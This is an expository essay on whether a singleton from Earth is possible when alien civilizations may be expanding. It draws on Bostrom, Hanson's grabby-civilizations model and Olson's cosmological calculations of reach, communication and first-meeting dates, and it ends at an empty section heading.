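# Alien expanding civilizations and the limits they set on a singleton from Earth

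## What a singleton is and why alien civilizations test the idea

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and people who study the long-term future use it when they ask whether Earth's descendants will act as one body or as many once they begin to settle other stars. One argument for a singleton is that without a common authority, settlers might race one another across space and waste much of what they reach. People who make this argument usually assume that there are no other civilizations. If other civilizations are also expanding, an authority on Earth would not govern them, even if it governed its own settlers perfectly.

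### Bostrom's definition

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Many different things could hold these powers. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human) whose plans nothing else could thwart. He also includes looser forms, in which shared values or a common moral code take the place of a government. A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with clashing goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its subjects hardly noticed it.

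All these forms can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but the joint result is one they would all have preferred to avoid. Bostrom's examples are arms races, extreme inequality after one group gains a decisive technological lead, evolutionary pressure towards bad outcomes, and a race to colonize space. He does not think a singleton is good in itself. If it goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it, and no neighbouring state can intervene, take in emigrants or set a better example. He thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He also thinks it might then last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it head off internal challengers, but this claim does not cover external ones.

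### Why an unregulated race might waste what it is run for

Bostrom's account of the colonization race relies on the economist Robin Hanson. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, meaning a probe able to found a colony, lands at an oasis, and the colony grows, then builds and launches more seeds. Hanson finds it hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty oasis against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, so in his model whoever lands first keeps it. Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, and how fast and how far to send its seeds. The colonies' values either differ from the start or drift apart over time.

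The arithmetic of the choice is short. Let R be what a colony can spend on seeds after growing for a while, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. The colony then leaves

G = R / (C × A)

surviving successors, as long as there are still empty oases to land on. Waiting raises R and so raises G, but it costs time.

Colonies that wait longer to launch can lose the frontier to colonies that launch sooner, even if they leave more successors. In an invented example, one colony grows for 100 years and places ten successors, while another launches after 60 years and places only one. With equal flight times, the faster line gains 40 years at every stop, so after ten stops it is 400 years ahead and landing on oases that the slower line would have taken. As long as colonies at the frontier leave more than one successor each, some of them can give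 up some of the surplus for a little more speed, and their descendants become the new frontier. This ends at G = 1, where a colony pours its resources into seeds and on average exactly one of them survives to found the next colony.

The same logic determines how many ordinary seeds a frontier colony would give up for sturdier ones. If the risk of loss is constant along the route, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed for one survivor to its square root. The colony would therefore trade a trillion ordinary seeds for a million that face half the risk. All the resources used this way gain the colony only position.

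Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Colonists "burn the commons" by using up the resources that support fast growth. They leave unused the resources that take longer to yield a return, which may include most of a star's light, because they can't wait for them and stay in the race. The larger loss is that few colonists stay to build anything lasting, because those who fall behind but share the values of those at the frontier hurry after them.

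A singleton could stop the mechanism by making its assumption about ownership false. One of a singleton's two powers is allocating territory, and a settler with a secure claim has no need to outrun anyone. Whether a singleton could enforce such claims across interstellar distances is a separate question.

The model may apply only partly to Earth's descendants, since it needs a long race among colonies that are free to act and varied enough for selection to work on. Settlers with other aims could also copy the racers while racing gives an advantage, then pursue their own aims when no empty oases remain ahead. Because the field is finite, a tiny handicap from keeping those aims need not defeat them, as it eventually would in an endless field. Hanson's model is the best known behind the case for controlling expansion, but he acknowledges that it leaves out the possibility of one wave of colonization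 running into another from a different source.

### Seeing, reaching and being reached

Most of the visible universe is permanently out of reach because nothing travels through space faster than light and the expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity holds some galaxies together, including the Milky Way and the other 54 members of its Local Group, but the space between such groups keeps expanding, and light crossing it makes less and less progress.

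Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates the limits in comoving distance, which measures separations on today's scale to factor out the expansion of space. Light that leaves Earth now can eventually reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away. The sphere within that distance is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. Probes can reach only part of it because they travel more slowly than light. The sphere's radius shrinks by about one light year a year, which puts roughly three more galaxies out of reach annually. In about 150 billion years, it will contain nothing outside the Local Group.

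Observers on Earth can see much further than anything launched from Earth could travel. Light and other signals from the early universe have had 13.8 billion years to travel, and they arrive from matter that now lies up to 46.4 billion light years away. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies visible in principle are reachable. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the boundary of reach lies at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched light), and most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past it. Light that those galaxies emit today will never reach Earth, so astronomers will never see them as they are now.

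Whether another civilization can reach Earth depends on when it set out. If it launches its first probes today, they can reach Earth only from within 16.5 billion light years, the same limit that applies to probes leaving Earth today. An earlier start widens the range. By Ord's figures, light that set out when the universe was 4.1 billion years old can eventually cover about 31 billion light years, so an old enough civilization could one day arrive from a place that no probe from Earth could ever reach.

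Some alien civilizations could already have reached the Milky Way. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that a civilization able to cross between stars could cross between galaxies with little extra difficulty. They sketch self-copying machines of about 30 grams, with braking rockets attached, and calculate that roughly six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch them at the whole reachable universe. By the same calculation, such probes could have reached the Milky Way by now from millions of other galaxies.

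Two expanding civilizations can also meet partway. If both begin expanding today at nearly the speed of light, each can reach up to 16.5 billion light years, so their territories can touch even if their homes are up to 33 billion light years apart.

These figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this. If the acceleration stopped for good, the boundary would disappear, and no one would be guaranteed to be out of range.

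### Four neighbours

Bostrom says that many singletons could exist at once if they were too far apart for causal contact. But he would not call a government of the whole Earth a singleton if there were self-governing settlements in space, or aliens, "within reach of Earth". The phrase leaves open who must be able to reach whom, and by when.

Suppose Earth's descendants and a civilization 25 billion light years away, beyond the horizon, both start expanding today. Neither home can ever affect the other, but if both frontiers move at close to light speed, they will meet, which brings the territories into causal contact. Bostrom's allowance for coexisting singletons clearly applies only if the homes are more than 33 billion light years apart, or even farther if one side began expanding long ago.

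Suppose that a frontier will reach Earth in a billion years, though whether that figure is realistic depends on models of how common expanding civilizations are. Earth might see no sign of it for most of that time. If the frontier moves at 99 per cent of light speed, the light from its departure arrives only shortly before it does, which gives Earth a warning for about the last hundredth of the journey. If Earth's descendants are expanding at a similar speed, they will meet it in about half the time. Whether a government on Earth counts as a singleton until then depends on how we read Bostrom's remark. If it is a rule about neighbours, the government is excluded from the start. But if it requires only the ability to prevent external threats, the government might still qualify, provided it could hold its territory when the newcomers came. Hanson (2008) uses his frontier model to argue that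 even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. On that view, Earth would keep its territory and lose only the chance to expand in one direction.

An older civilization might already be watching Earth without any visible sign. A world government could then disarm every rival it knew of and pass every test it could devise, yet rule only because the watchers allowed it. It would not be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, which requires the actual power to prevent external threats, whatever the government believes. Earth might even lie inside another civilization's singleton, one that enforces a few conditions and otherwise stays hidden. There is no positive evidence for this, but the travel times that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate do not rule it out, and a government's power over humans, however great, has no bearing on it.

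The last neighbour is a civilization that astronomers can see but nobody will ever meet. Distance alone does not rule out contact. Suppose a telescope picks up signs of a civilization in a galaxy now 20 billion light years away. The light left when the universe was less than 4.1 billion years old, which is very early for a civilization. No probe from Earth can reach that galaxy, but probes that left it when the light did might still reach Earth. Light leaving at that moment can eventually cover 36.5 billion light years, the 20 billion it has already crossed plus another 16.5 billion, so a frontier that kept up more than about 55 per cent of light speed would arrive. A visible civilization is therefore safely out of contact only if it stays at home or spreads slowly, and if Earth's descendants do not go far enough to meet it. It would then pose no military threat to a singleton on Earth, but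 it would matter as evidence, because one visible civilization makes others more likely.

### Supremacy at home and supremacy over everything within reach

Much of the trouble comes from confusing two claims about power. An agency has supremacy at home if nobody can overturn it in the region where it lives, whether a planet, a galaxy or the Local Group. It has supremacy over everything within reach if nobody can contest any place its probes could get to. Bostrom's condition that a singleton can prevent threats to its existence mainly requires supremacy at home. His exclusion of governments with alien neighbours requires something closer to supremacy over everything within reach. So does the argument from the colonization race, because aliens, like humans, can claim any empty oasis they reach first.

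Supremacy over everything within reach is hard to hold even without aliens. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, asks how much of a growing civilization can stay in touch with its home galaxy. He treats the greatest distance light can still travel, 16.6 billion light years on his figures, as a budget. A settler ship moving at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of the budget in getting to a colony at distance R, and every later signal between colony and home uses up another R. The furthest colony that can exchange n signals with home therefore lies at

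R_n = v × 16.6 / (1 + v × n) billion light years,

and the share of the civilization's final volume inside that distance is 1/(1 + v × n)³.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes that travel at 50, 80 and 99 per cent of light speed. If the whole frontier kept up those speeds, Olson's formula would give the following shares.

| Frontier speed (share of light speed) | Share of the reachable universe settled | Share of settled volume that can signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
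|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 30% | 13% |
| 80% | 51% | 17% | 6% |
| 99% | 97% | 13% | 4% |

If settlers expand at close to the speed of light, no message from seven-eighths of the territory they finally occupy can ever reach home. The government that sent them would never learn of a rebellion or a war with aliens there. But gravity holds the Local Group together, so cosmic expansion doesn't limit communication within it, and settlers in the nearest large galaxy outside it could still exchange about 2,770 signals with the Milky Way.

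A government that rules by receiving reports and responding to them could thus be supreme at home and over a modest region around it. Further out, settlers could stay united only through values or instructions fixed before they left. Some of Bostrom's looser singletons could take that form, but they could not concentrate their forces, and a colony that met aliens beyond the communication limit would have to deal with them without advice from home.

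Olson also shows that how far an agency expands can depend on its motives. An agency that cared only about its home galaxy would gain nothing from territory from which nothing could ever be sent back, so it would presumably stop at the limit. One that valued what happened beyond the limit for its own sake would keep expanding, and only this kind of agency would have a problem with rivals there.

### Unavoidable threats and absent opponents

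If "any threats" is read literally, perhaps no agency could have the power to prevent them. *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on the blog Technically Exists, presents this argument. An inevitable threat eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat does this to every possible agency. The candidates are mostly ways for the universe to end: heat death, in which no usable energy remains; a Big Rip, in which expansion tears all matter apart; or a collapse back into a singularity. Another is vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and might destroy everything in its path. If any of these is real, no agency can prevent all threats to itself, so nothing is a singleton in the full sense.

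The argument refutes the literal wording but barely weakens the concept. Bostrom mentions existence and supremacy together, and heat death would end a government without putting anyone else in power. It makes more sense to require only that a singleton can stop other agents from removing or overruling it. This narrower reading still covers alien civilizations. They cannot be universal inevitable threats under the blog's definition, because an agency that causes a threat could have avoided causing it. But a much older civilization could still be an inevitable threat to Earth in particular, since no policy adopted here would stop it.

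Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* assumes that a singleton has no outside opponents. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes his wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A set of capabilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton that had them could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton here is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and a wise one is also patient and alert to existential risks, the dangers that could end a civilization or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that present human intelligence would pass it. Such a takeover would make at least 10^85 computational operations possible, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives.

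The 2005 text required the agency to be able to keep itself safe from outsiders, whereas the threshold assumes that safety from the start. That is a fair way to ask what coordination and patience could achieve in an empty universe, but it doesn't show how the same agency would fare in an occupied one, where its strength relative to others would matter. Elsewhere the chapter does use a relative measure, counting an ability such as strategy or technological research as a "superpower" only if it far exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the global civilization. If the comparison included a civilization a million years older, an agency that dominated Earth might have no superpowers. A lone singleton that waits loses about three galaxies a year to cosmic expansion, and one with rivals may also lose whatever they settle in the meantime.

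How much this matters in practice depends on whether expanding rivals exist, how soon Earth's descendants would meet them, and what those rivals could do. Rivals who can only take empty galaxies limit the size of a singleton's domain, while rivals who can destroy defended galaxies threaten the singleton itself. If the danger is real, the remaining question is whether to expand sooner, control the settlers more tightly, try to do both, or keep the same plans as in an empty universe.

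## How models of expanding civilizations date the first meeting

The date when Earth's descendants would first meet another expanding civilization depends on how often such civilizations appear and how fast they spread. Nobody has detected one, so modellers rely on two pieces of indirect evidence: humans appeared 13.8 billion years after the big bang, and no alien territory is visible in the sky. The physicist S. Jay Olson worked out how expanding civilizations would fill the universe, given their frequency and speed. Hanson and three co-authors later simplified his approach and estimated that the first meeting would happen between about 200 million and 2 billion years from now.

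### Spheres that start at random

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, borrows the mathematics of phase transitions, such as boiling, in which bubbles form at random points and grow until they fill the whole volume. In his model, civilizations take the place of the bubbles. Each appears at a random place and sends self-copying probes in all directions at a speed v, measured against the galaxies they pass, so its territory is a growing sphere. The share of space that nobody has claimed by time t is

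g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′),

with the integral running from the big bang to t. Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations appeared at an earlier time t′, per unit of comoving volume. V(t′,t) is the comoving volume that a civilization starting at t′ holds by time t:

V(t′,t) = (4π/3) × [∫ v dt″ / a(t″)]³,

with this integral running from t′ to t. The scale factor a(t″) is the size of the universe at each moment relative to today. Dividing by it converts the distance a probe covers into today's scale, on which an early journey counts for more because the universe was smaller.

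Multiplying f by V and summing over all earlier times gives the average number of spheres that would have covered a given point by now. If civilizations start independently, the chance that no sphere has reached the point is e raised to the power of minus that average. An average of 0.69 leaves half of space unclaimed, an average of 1 leaves 37 per cent, and an average of 3 leaves 5 per cent.

The integral also counts civilizations that would have started inside territory someone else already held. They don't affect the answer, because a sphere that starts inside another and grows at the same speed never gets out. This shortcut requires all civilizations to expand at the same speed. Olson (2018) defends that assumption in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* by pointing to the resources that faster travel requires. Engineers on Earth are already working on probes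 that would travel at a fifth of light speed, while the resources needed to go faster must become infinite somewhere below light speed. Any advanced civilization that wanted as much territory as possible would run into the same practical limit.

V grows with the cube of v, so speed matters far more than frequency. Expanders moving at a tenth of the speed must be a thousand times as common to fill the same share of space. Olson uses a baseline, which he does not present as the most probable case, of half of light speed and one new expander per billion years in each cube of space about 4.6 billion light years on a side. Even at that rate, expanders already hold about 88 per cent of the universe. A civilization starting today would end up with some 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. That is about one 8,000th of the volume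 it could settle at the same speed in a universe with no other expanders.

### What humanity's arrival date implies

Astronomy gives the shape of f(t). Olson starts from the star formation rate, allows time for the heavy elements in rocky planets to build up, and assumes that intelligence appears 4.5 to 6 billion years after a planet forms. Its height is much harder to estimate. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, write the height as the rate at which civilizations reach humanity's stage multiplied by the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand, and nobody knows either factor to within several orders of magnitude.

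Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion*, avoids this problem by using humanity's date of arrival. A civilization like ours can only arise in a galaxy that nobody has claimed, so the number arising at time t is proportional to f(t) × g(t). If expanders were very common, g would have fallen almost to zero long ago, and a civilization would be very unlikely to appear as late as ours did. Olson therefore looks for the curve heights that would make humanity's arrival date average, one standard deviation late, or two standard deviations late. Combining these three cases with nine expansion speeds and three histories of sterilizing cosmic explosions gives 81 scenarios.

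The share of the universe that expanders hold now depends heavily on which case is right. Without the explosions, Olson's figures imply that they hold about 3 per cent of space if humanity arrived at the average date, 37 per cent if it is one standard deviation late, and about 80 per cent if it is two. These shares are the same at every expansion speed, since faster expanders have to be rarer to produce the same arrival date. Olson also suggests a rough upper limit on the rate at which expanders appear, which is the rate that would make unclaimed space disappear fastest today. Space would disappear more slowly at a lower rate because there would be fewer expanders to claim it, and at a higher rate because less of it would be left. At the limit, expanders would hold 63 per cent of the universe, and humanity would be among the last 7 to 10 per cent of civilizations to arise in an untouched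 galaxy.

All of this assumes that humanity's arrival date is fairly typical of civilizations like ours, an anthropic premise that not everyone accepts.

### Hard steps and the puzzle of early humans

The timing of humanity's appearance looks ordinary on Olson's curve. If nobody expanded, the average civilization would appear 14.9 billion years after the big bang, give or take about 5 billion. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, use a different curve, on which humans look very early.

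Their curve comes from a model of evolution that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Suppose a planet must pass through n hard steps, one after another, before it produces a technological civilization. Step i would take a time aᵢ on average, and each aᵢ is far longer than the time T for which the planet stays habitable. Most planets never finish. The chance that one does is approximately

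P = Tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ).

How hard the steps are affects the size of this chance but not how it depends on time. With six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance of success by 64. Researchers have used the same mathematics to describe the onset of cancer since 1953. A cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous, so almost no cell does, but a body has so many cells that about 40 per cent of people develop the disease.

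On the rare planets that complete all n hard steps within the habitable window T, the steps are on average T/(n + 1) apart, however much they differ in difficulty. The average gap between the last step and the end of habitability is the same, so n can be estimated from Earth's history. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, of which roughly 1.1 billion remain before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life. If 1.1 billion years is a typical gap, n is about 3.9. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and if that is the typical gap, n is about 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a conservative middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

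The lower figure depends on how much longer Earth can support complex life. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that a longer remaining lifetime implies proportionally fewer hard steps. If complex life had 2 billion years left instead of 1.1, the same calculation would give only about two. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills et al., 2024) challenges the hard-steps model itself.

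The power law makes humans look early because most stars live much longer than the Sun. About 95 per cent outlive it, some lasting roughly 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Most civilizations should therefore appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. With six hard steps, humans would be in about the first tenth of advanced life to arise even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years.

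One possible answer to the puzzle is that small, long-lived stars are bad places for life. Their planets may always keep the same face towards the star, and flares may strip away their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this works only if such planets are almost entirely unsuitable for life. They also doubt that advanced life can arise only by a path like Earth's, since many planets seem to be ocean worlds, where most of these problems would hardly matter. Olson's baseline curve leaves out long-lived planets, so the puzzle doesn't arise. Anyone who shares that assumption has much less need for the explanation that Hanson and colleagues go on to offer.

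### The deadline and the three parameters

Their explanation is that expanding civilizations set a deadline. If these civilizations soon fill the universe, no new civilization can arise in empty space after that, however many planets remain habitable. Humans are early among the civilizations that would arise in an undisturbed universe, but not among those that arise before the deadline.

Hanson and colleagues call the civilizations that impose the deadline "grabby". A grabby civilization expands at the same speed as the others, visibly changes the space it holds, prevents other grabby civilizations from arising there, and lasts until another one displaces it. A quiet civilization fails to expand, last or make visible changes. The chance that a grabby civilization has started in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another one has already taken the region. The model's only parameters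 are therefore the power n, the timescale k and the expansion speed s.

A simulation of these rules scatters up to 100 million possible starting points at random through a box of space and time, with later times more likely according to the power law. It then deletes every point that lies inside the sphere of an earlier civilization. Changing s rescales the distances between the remaining points, and changing k rescales times and distances together. Only changing n alters the basic pattern, with a higher n packing the starting dates more closely together.

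Hanson and colleagues estimate n from Earth's history, then adjust it because the power for a whole galaxy tends to be larger than the power for a single planet. To estimate k, they treat the present as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations start. Humans have not started one, but they might within about ten million years, which is almost no time on this scale. Hanson and colleagues compare this to standing on an unfamiliar planet and judging how high you could jump. You could infer something about the planet's gravity from your estimate even if you never jumped.

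Hanson and colleagues have to estimate the speed s from astronomical observations. In their simulations, grabby civilizations hold between a third and a half of the universe at the average starting date, and any territory visible from elsewhere usually looks much larger than the full moon. Astronomers have seen nothing like this, so they conclude that grabby civilizations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

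### Why fast expanders are rarely seen before they arrive

It may seem odd to infer a high speed from an empty sky, but the geometry is simple. Take a static universe and a civilization that started expanding a time T ago. Its light has reached Earth if it started within a distance cT, where c is the speed of light, and its probes have reached Earth if it started within vT. Astronomers can watch it coming only if it started between those two distances. With v as a fraction of light speed, the smaller sphere has v³ times the volume of the larger one, which leaves a share of

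1 − v³

for civilizations that are visible but have not arrived. The share is the same for every starting time, so it applies to the whole of Earth's past light cone, the set of places and times from which light could have reached Earth by now. It is 88 per cent at half of light speed and 27 per cent at nine-tenths. Cosmic expansion does not change it if probes keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies around them, because it affects both distances equally.

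The shrinking window is only part of the reason that fast expanders are hard to spot. They also have to be rarer than slow ones to leave the same share of the universe unclaimed. Olson combines the two effects in a formula for the chance of seeing at least one expander from an unclaimed galaxy when expanders hold a share h of the universe:

P = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1).

It does not depend on when or how often civilizations appear. The third column below applies it to a half-filled universe. The last two columns give the average number of visible expanders in Olson's scenarios without sterilizing explosions.

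| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Share of past light cone where a starter would be visible but not yet here | Chance of seeing at least one if half of space is claimed | Average number visible, humanity at the average date | Average number visible, humanity one standard deviation late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | 1.2 | 16 |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 66% | 73% | 0.07 | 0.86 |
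| 90% | 27% | 23% | 0.01 | 0.17 |

If expanders moving at half of light speed had already claimed half of space, a young civilization would have roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing an empty sky. If they moved at nine-tenths of light speed, it would normally see one. If very little of space is claimed, though, the sky will probably look empty unless expanders are very slow. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against a crowded universe of slow expanders, but it does not show that the universe is crowded with fast ones. To reach their conclusion about speed, Hanson and colleagues also need the deadline argument that much of space is already taken.

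A delay between the arrival of probes and any visible change to a galaxy makes detection even harder. In one extreme case that Olson models, probes travel at 94 per cent of light speed and take 800 million years to transform the galaxies they reach. The expanders already hold 98.8 per cent of the universe, yet observers in only 2.5 per cent of the remaining space can see any sign of them. Slow expanders would be much easier to see. When Olson adds civilizations that spread at only 1 per cent of light speed but appear 100,000 times as often as the fast ones, transformed galaxies soon become visible from almost everywhere.

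The inference fails if grabby civilizations don't look different from a distance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that expansion may be hard to observe, in which case the model limits the number of expanding civilizations more than their visibility. Hanson and colleagues allow for a similar case, in which the changes are too subtle for astronomers to have noticed so far. The rest of their model would still work, but the sky's appearance would no longer be evidence of how fast civilizations expand. Slower civilizations would then leave many faint circular borders across the sky, which astronomers could look for.

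### Estimated dates and distances

Using all three parameters, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They estimate that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that Earth's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the density of galaxies they assume, those territories would be spheres with radii of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 billion light years, so neighbouring civilizations would have started about 0.5 to 3 billion light years apart.

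The averages hide a wide spread. The table gives the middle half of the results for two of their scenarios.

| | Power 6, half of light speed | Power 12, three-quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Date when a grabby civilization starts (billion years after the big bang) | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
| Share of the universe already held at that date | 17% to 68% | 19% to 71% |
| Time from start to first meeting (billion years) | 0.49 to 2.2 | 0.19 to 0.88 |

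Meetings come sooner in the second scenario mainly because its higher power makes civilizations start closer together in time. There is a 1 per cent chance of a much earlier meeting, within 19 million years in the first scenario and 6 million in the second. In the first scenario, at least three-quarters of new civilizations can see another civilization's territory from the start, which fits poorly with our seeing none. This mismatch favours expansion faster than half the speed of light, and faster expanders would give less warning.

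These times come from simulations in which both sides expand. If Earth's descendants stayed at home, the alien frontier would have to cover the whole distance, and it would reach Earth after roughly 1 to 5 billion years instead of meeting them after 0.5 to 2.2 billion.

Estimates of the wait before the first meeting are least reliable when the wait is longest. A power law describes the appearance of civilizations well while habitable stars are still forming in large numbers, but less well once star formation has declined. If humanity is one of the first grabby civilizations, most of the others will start in that later period, and Earth's descendants will have a long wait and a large territory.

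A simpler model shows how much the date depends on assuming that humanity's arrival is typical. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping 2026) omits the hard steps and assumes that every galaxy produces expanders at the same constant rate after a chosen starting date. If expanders could start 4.5 billion years after the big bang and moved at a tenth of light speed, they would fill half of the universe today even if only one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. If they moved near light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. In either case, a rate ten times higher would leave only a thousandth of the universe empty.

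Kipping does not predict when a meeting will happen, because the basic model does not fix the rate. In an approximation that leaves out the recent acceleration of cosmic expansion, the time it takes to fill half of the universe varies with the inverse square root of the rate. A hundredfold error in the rate would therefore change that time tenfold, and the rate is uncertain by many more orders of magnitude than that. Hanson and colleagues can narrow the date of the first meeting to within a factor of ten only because they treat the present as a typical starting date for a grabby civilization.

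The grabby civilizations model can also be used to estimate how common quiet civilizations would have to be for us to expect another civilization in the Milky Way. If grabby civilizations grow out of quiet ones, and only one quiet civilization in R makes the change, a larger R means more quiet civilizations for each grabby one. With a power of 6 and expansion near light speed, R has to exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one to be active now, if they last a million years on average, R has to exceed 10 million. At half of light speed, the first threshold falls by a factor of eight and the second by a factor of four.

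If a civilization like ours has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming grabby, then the Milky Way has probably never had another civilization like ours. A singleton from Earth would then be unlikely to find rivals among nearby stars, and its first serious rival would probably come from hundreds of millions of light years away.

### What a singleton could change about the meeting

If these estimates are roughly right, no policy on Earth can prevent the meeting. The other civilization is probably already on its way or will start regardless of what anyone here does. It will keep expanding until it meets another civilization, so it would reach even a singleton that never launched a probe. The expansion of the universe would offer no protection at the distances Hanson and colleagues estimate. Grabby civilizations would have to be roughly 500 times rarer than even the lowest of these estimates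 for Earth's descendants to be out of reach of one starting today, with both sides expanding at three-quarters of light speed.

A singleton can still affect where the meeting happens. Suppose the nearest frontier is now a billion light years away and approaching at three-quarters of light speed. If Earth's descendants start today and we ignore cosmic expansion, the meeting takes place as follows.

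| Speed of Earth's expansion (share of light speed) | Time until the meeting | Distance of the meeting from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (stays at home) | 1.33 billion years | 0 |
| 25% | 1.00 billion years | 250 million light years |
| 50% | 0.80 billion years | 400 million light years |
| 75% | 0.67 billion years | 500 million light years |

A civilization that expands faster meets its neighbours sooner and further from home. If Earth were surrounded by neighbours at similar distances, settlers travelling at 50 per cent of light speed would end up with about half the volume of space that they would at 75 per cent. Starting later would also bring the border closer to Earth, though how much that matters compared with the reasons for waiting is a separate question.

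A singleton with rivals could also govern a larger share of its territory. In an empty universe, settlers in most of the territory could never send a message home, but the territories that Hanson and colleagues predict are much smaller. By Olson's communication formula, settlers moving at three-quarters of light speed could exchange about 30 signals with home from a border 500 million light years away, and at least nine from the edge of the largest territories. Each message would take hundreds of millions of years or more, so the government could not direct a battle, but it could eventually receive news from the border and reply.

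Hanson and colleagues do not predict what happens when two frontiers meet. To count galaxies, they assume each side stops and keeps what it holds, but the model would fit the evidence equally well if the two sides went to war.

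## How far the evidence supports the existence of rivals

The dates and distances that Hanson and colleagues calculate apply only if expanding civilizations exist. Their case that they do has four premises.

1. Evolution must pass several hard steps to produce a technological civilization.
2. Many planets of long-lived stars are suitable for advanced life.
3. Humanity is a typical sample of the civilizations that arise independently.
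4. Expanding civilizations visibly change the space they hold and stop others from arising there.

The first three premises make humanity look surprisingly early, and the fourth sets a deadline that would explain why. Critics dispute every premise, but how far the evidence supports the existence of rivals depends most on the third, because philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence.

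### Whether evolution has hard steps

Carter's original argument compared the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers with the lifetime of the Sun. If evolution needed much less time, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth, since he could think of nothing that would have delayed our evolution. If it needed about the same time, the match between the biological and stellar timescales would be a coincidence. He concluded that evolution typically needs far longer, and that humans exist through rare luck.

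Mills and three co-authors reply in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that a lack of oxygen could have delayed evolution. Humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals need far less, but the atmosphere had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of that history. Each step may therefore have come fairly soon after conditions allowed it.

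Supporters of the model usually list five hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which suggests that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first lineage to make a step may have taken over the available habitats and shut out later ones, or other lineages may have made the same step and died out without trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, which biologists long believed only the ancestors of algae and plants had done. Biologists know of three such amoeba species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

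Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They acknowledge that the five candidate steps are spaced roughly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. Their alternative also requires the build-up of oxygen to be likely on a planet like Earth. If it was unlikely, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend a version with two main obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code and the machinery that interprets it depend on each other, so they had to develop together. Genes, for instance, specify the molecules that translate genes into proteins. The paper's mathematical analysis suggests that only narrow evolutionary paths lead through such a transition, but the paper presents this as a conjecture.

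The argument from earliness is weaker if intelligence took fewer hard steps to evolve. If it took none, the power law disappears, along with most of the evidence for a deadline. But a weaker argument for rivals doesn't make them less likely. If intelligence evolves easily, it is harder to explain why nobody has already taken the Milky Way, since by Kipping's figures even very rare expanders would have filled the universe by now. If Mills and colleagues are right and civilizations are common, almost none of them can have become fast expanders.

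### Planets of long-lived stars

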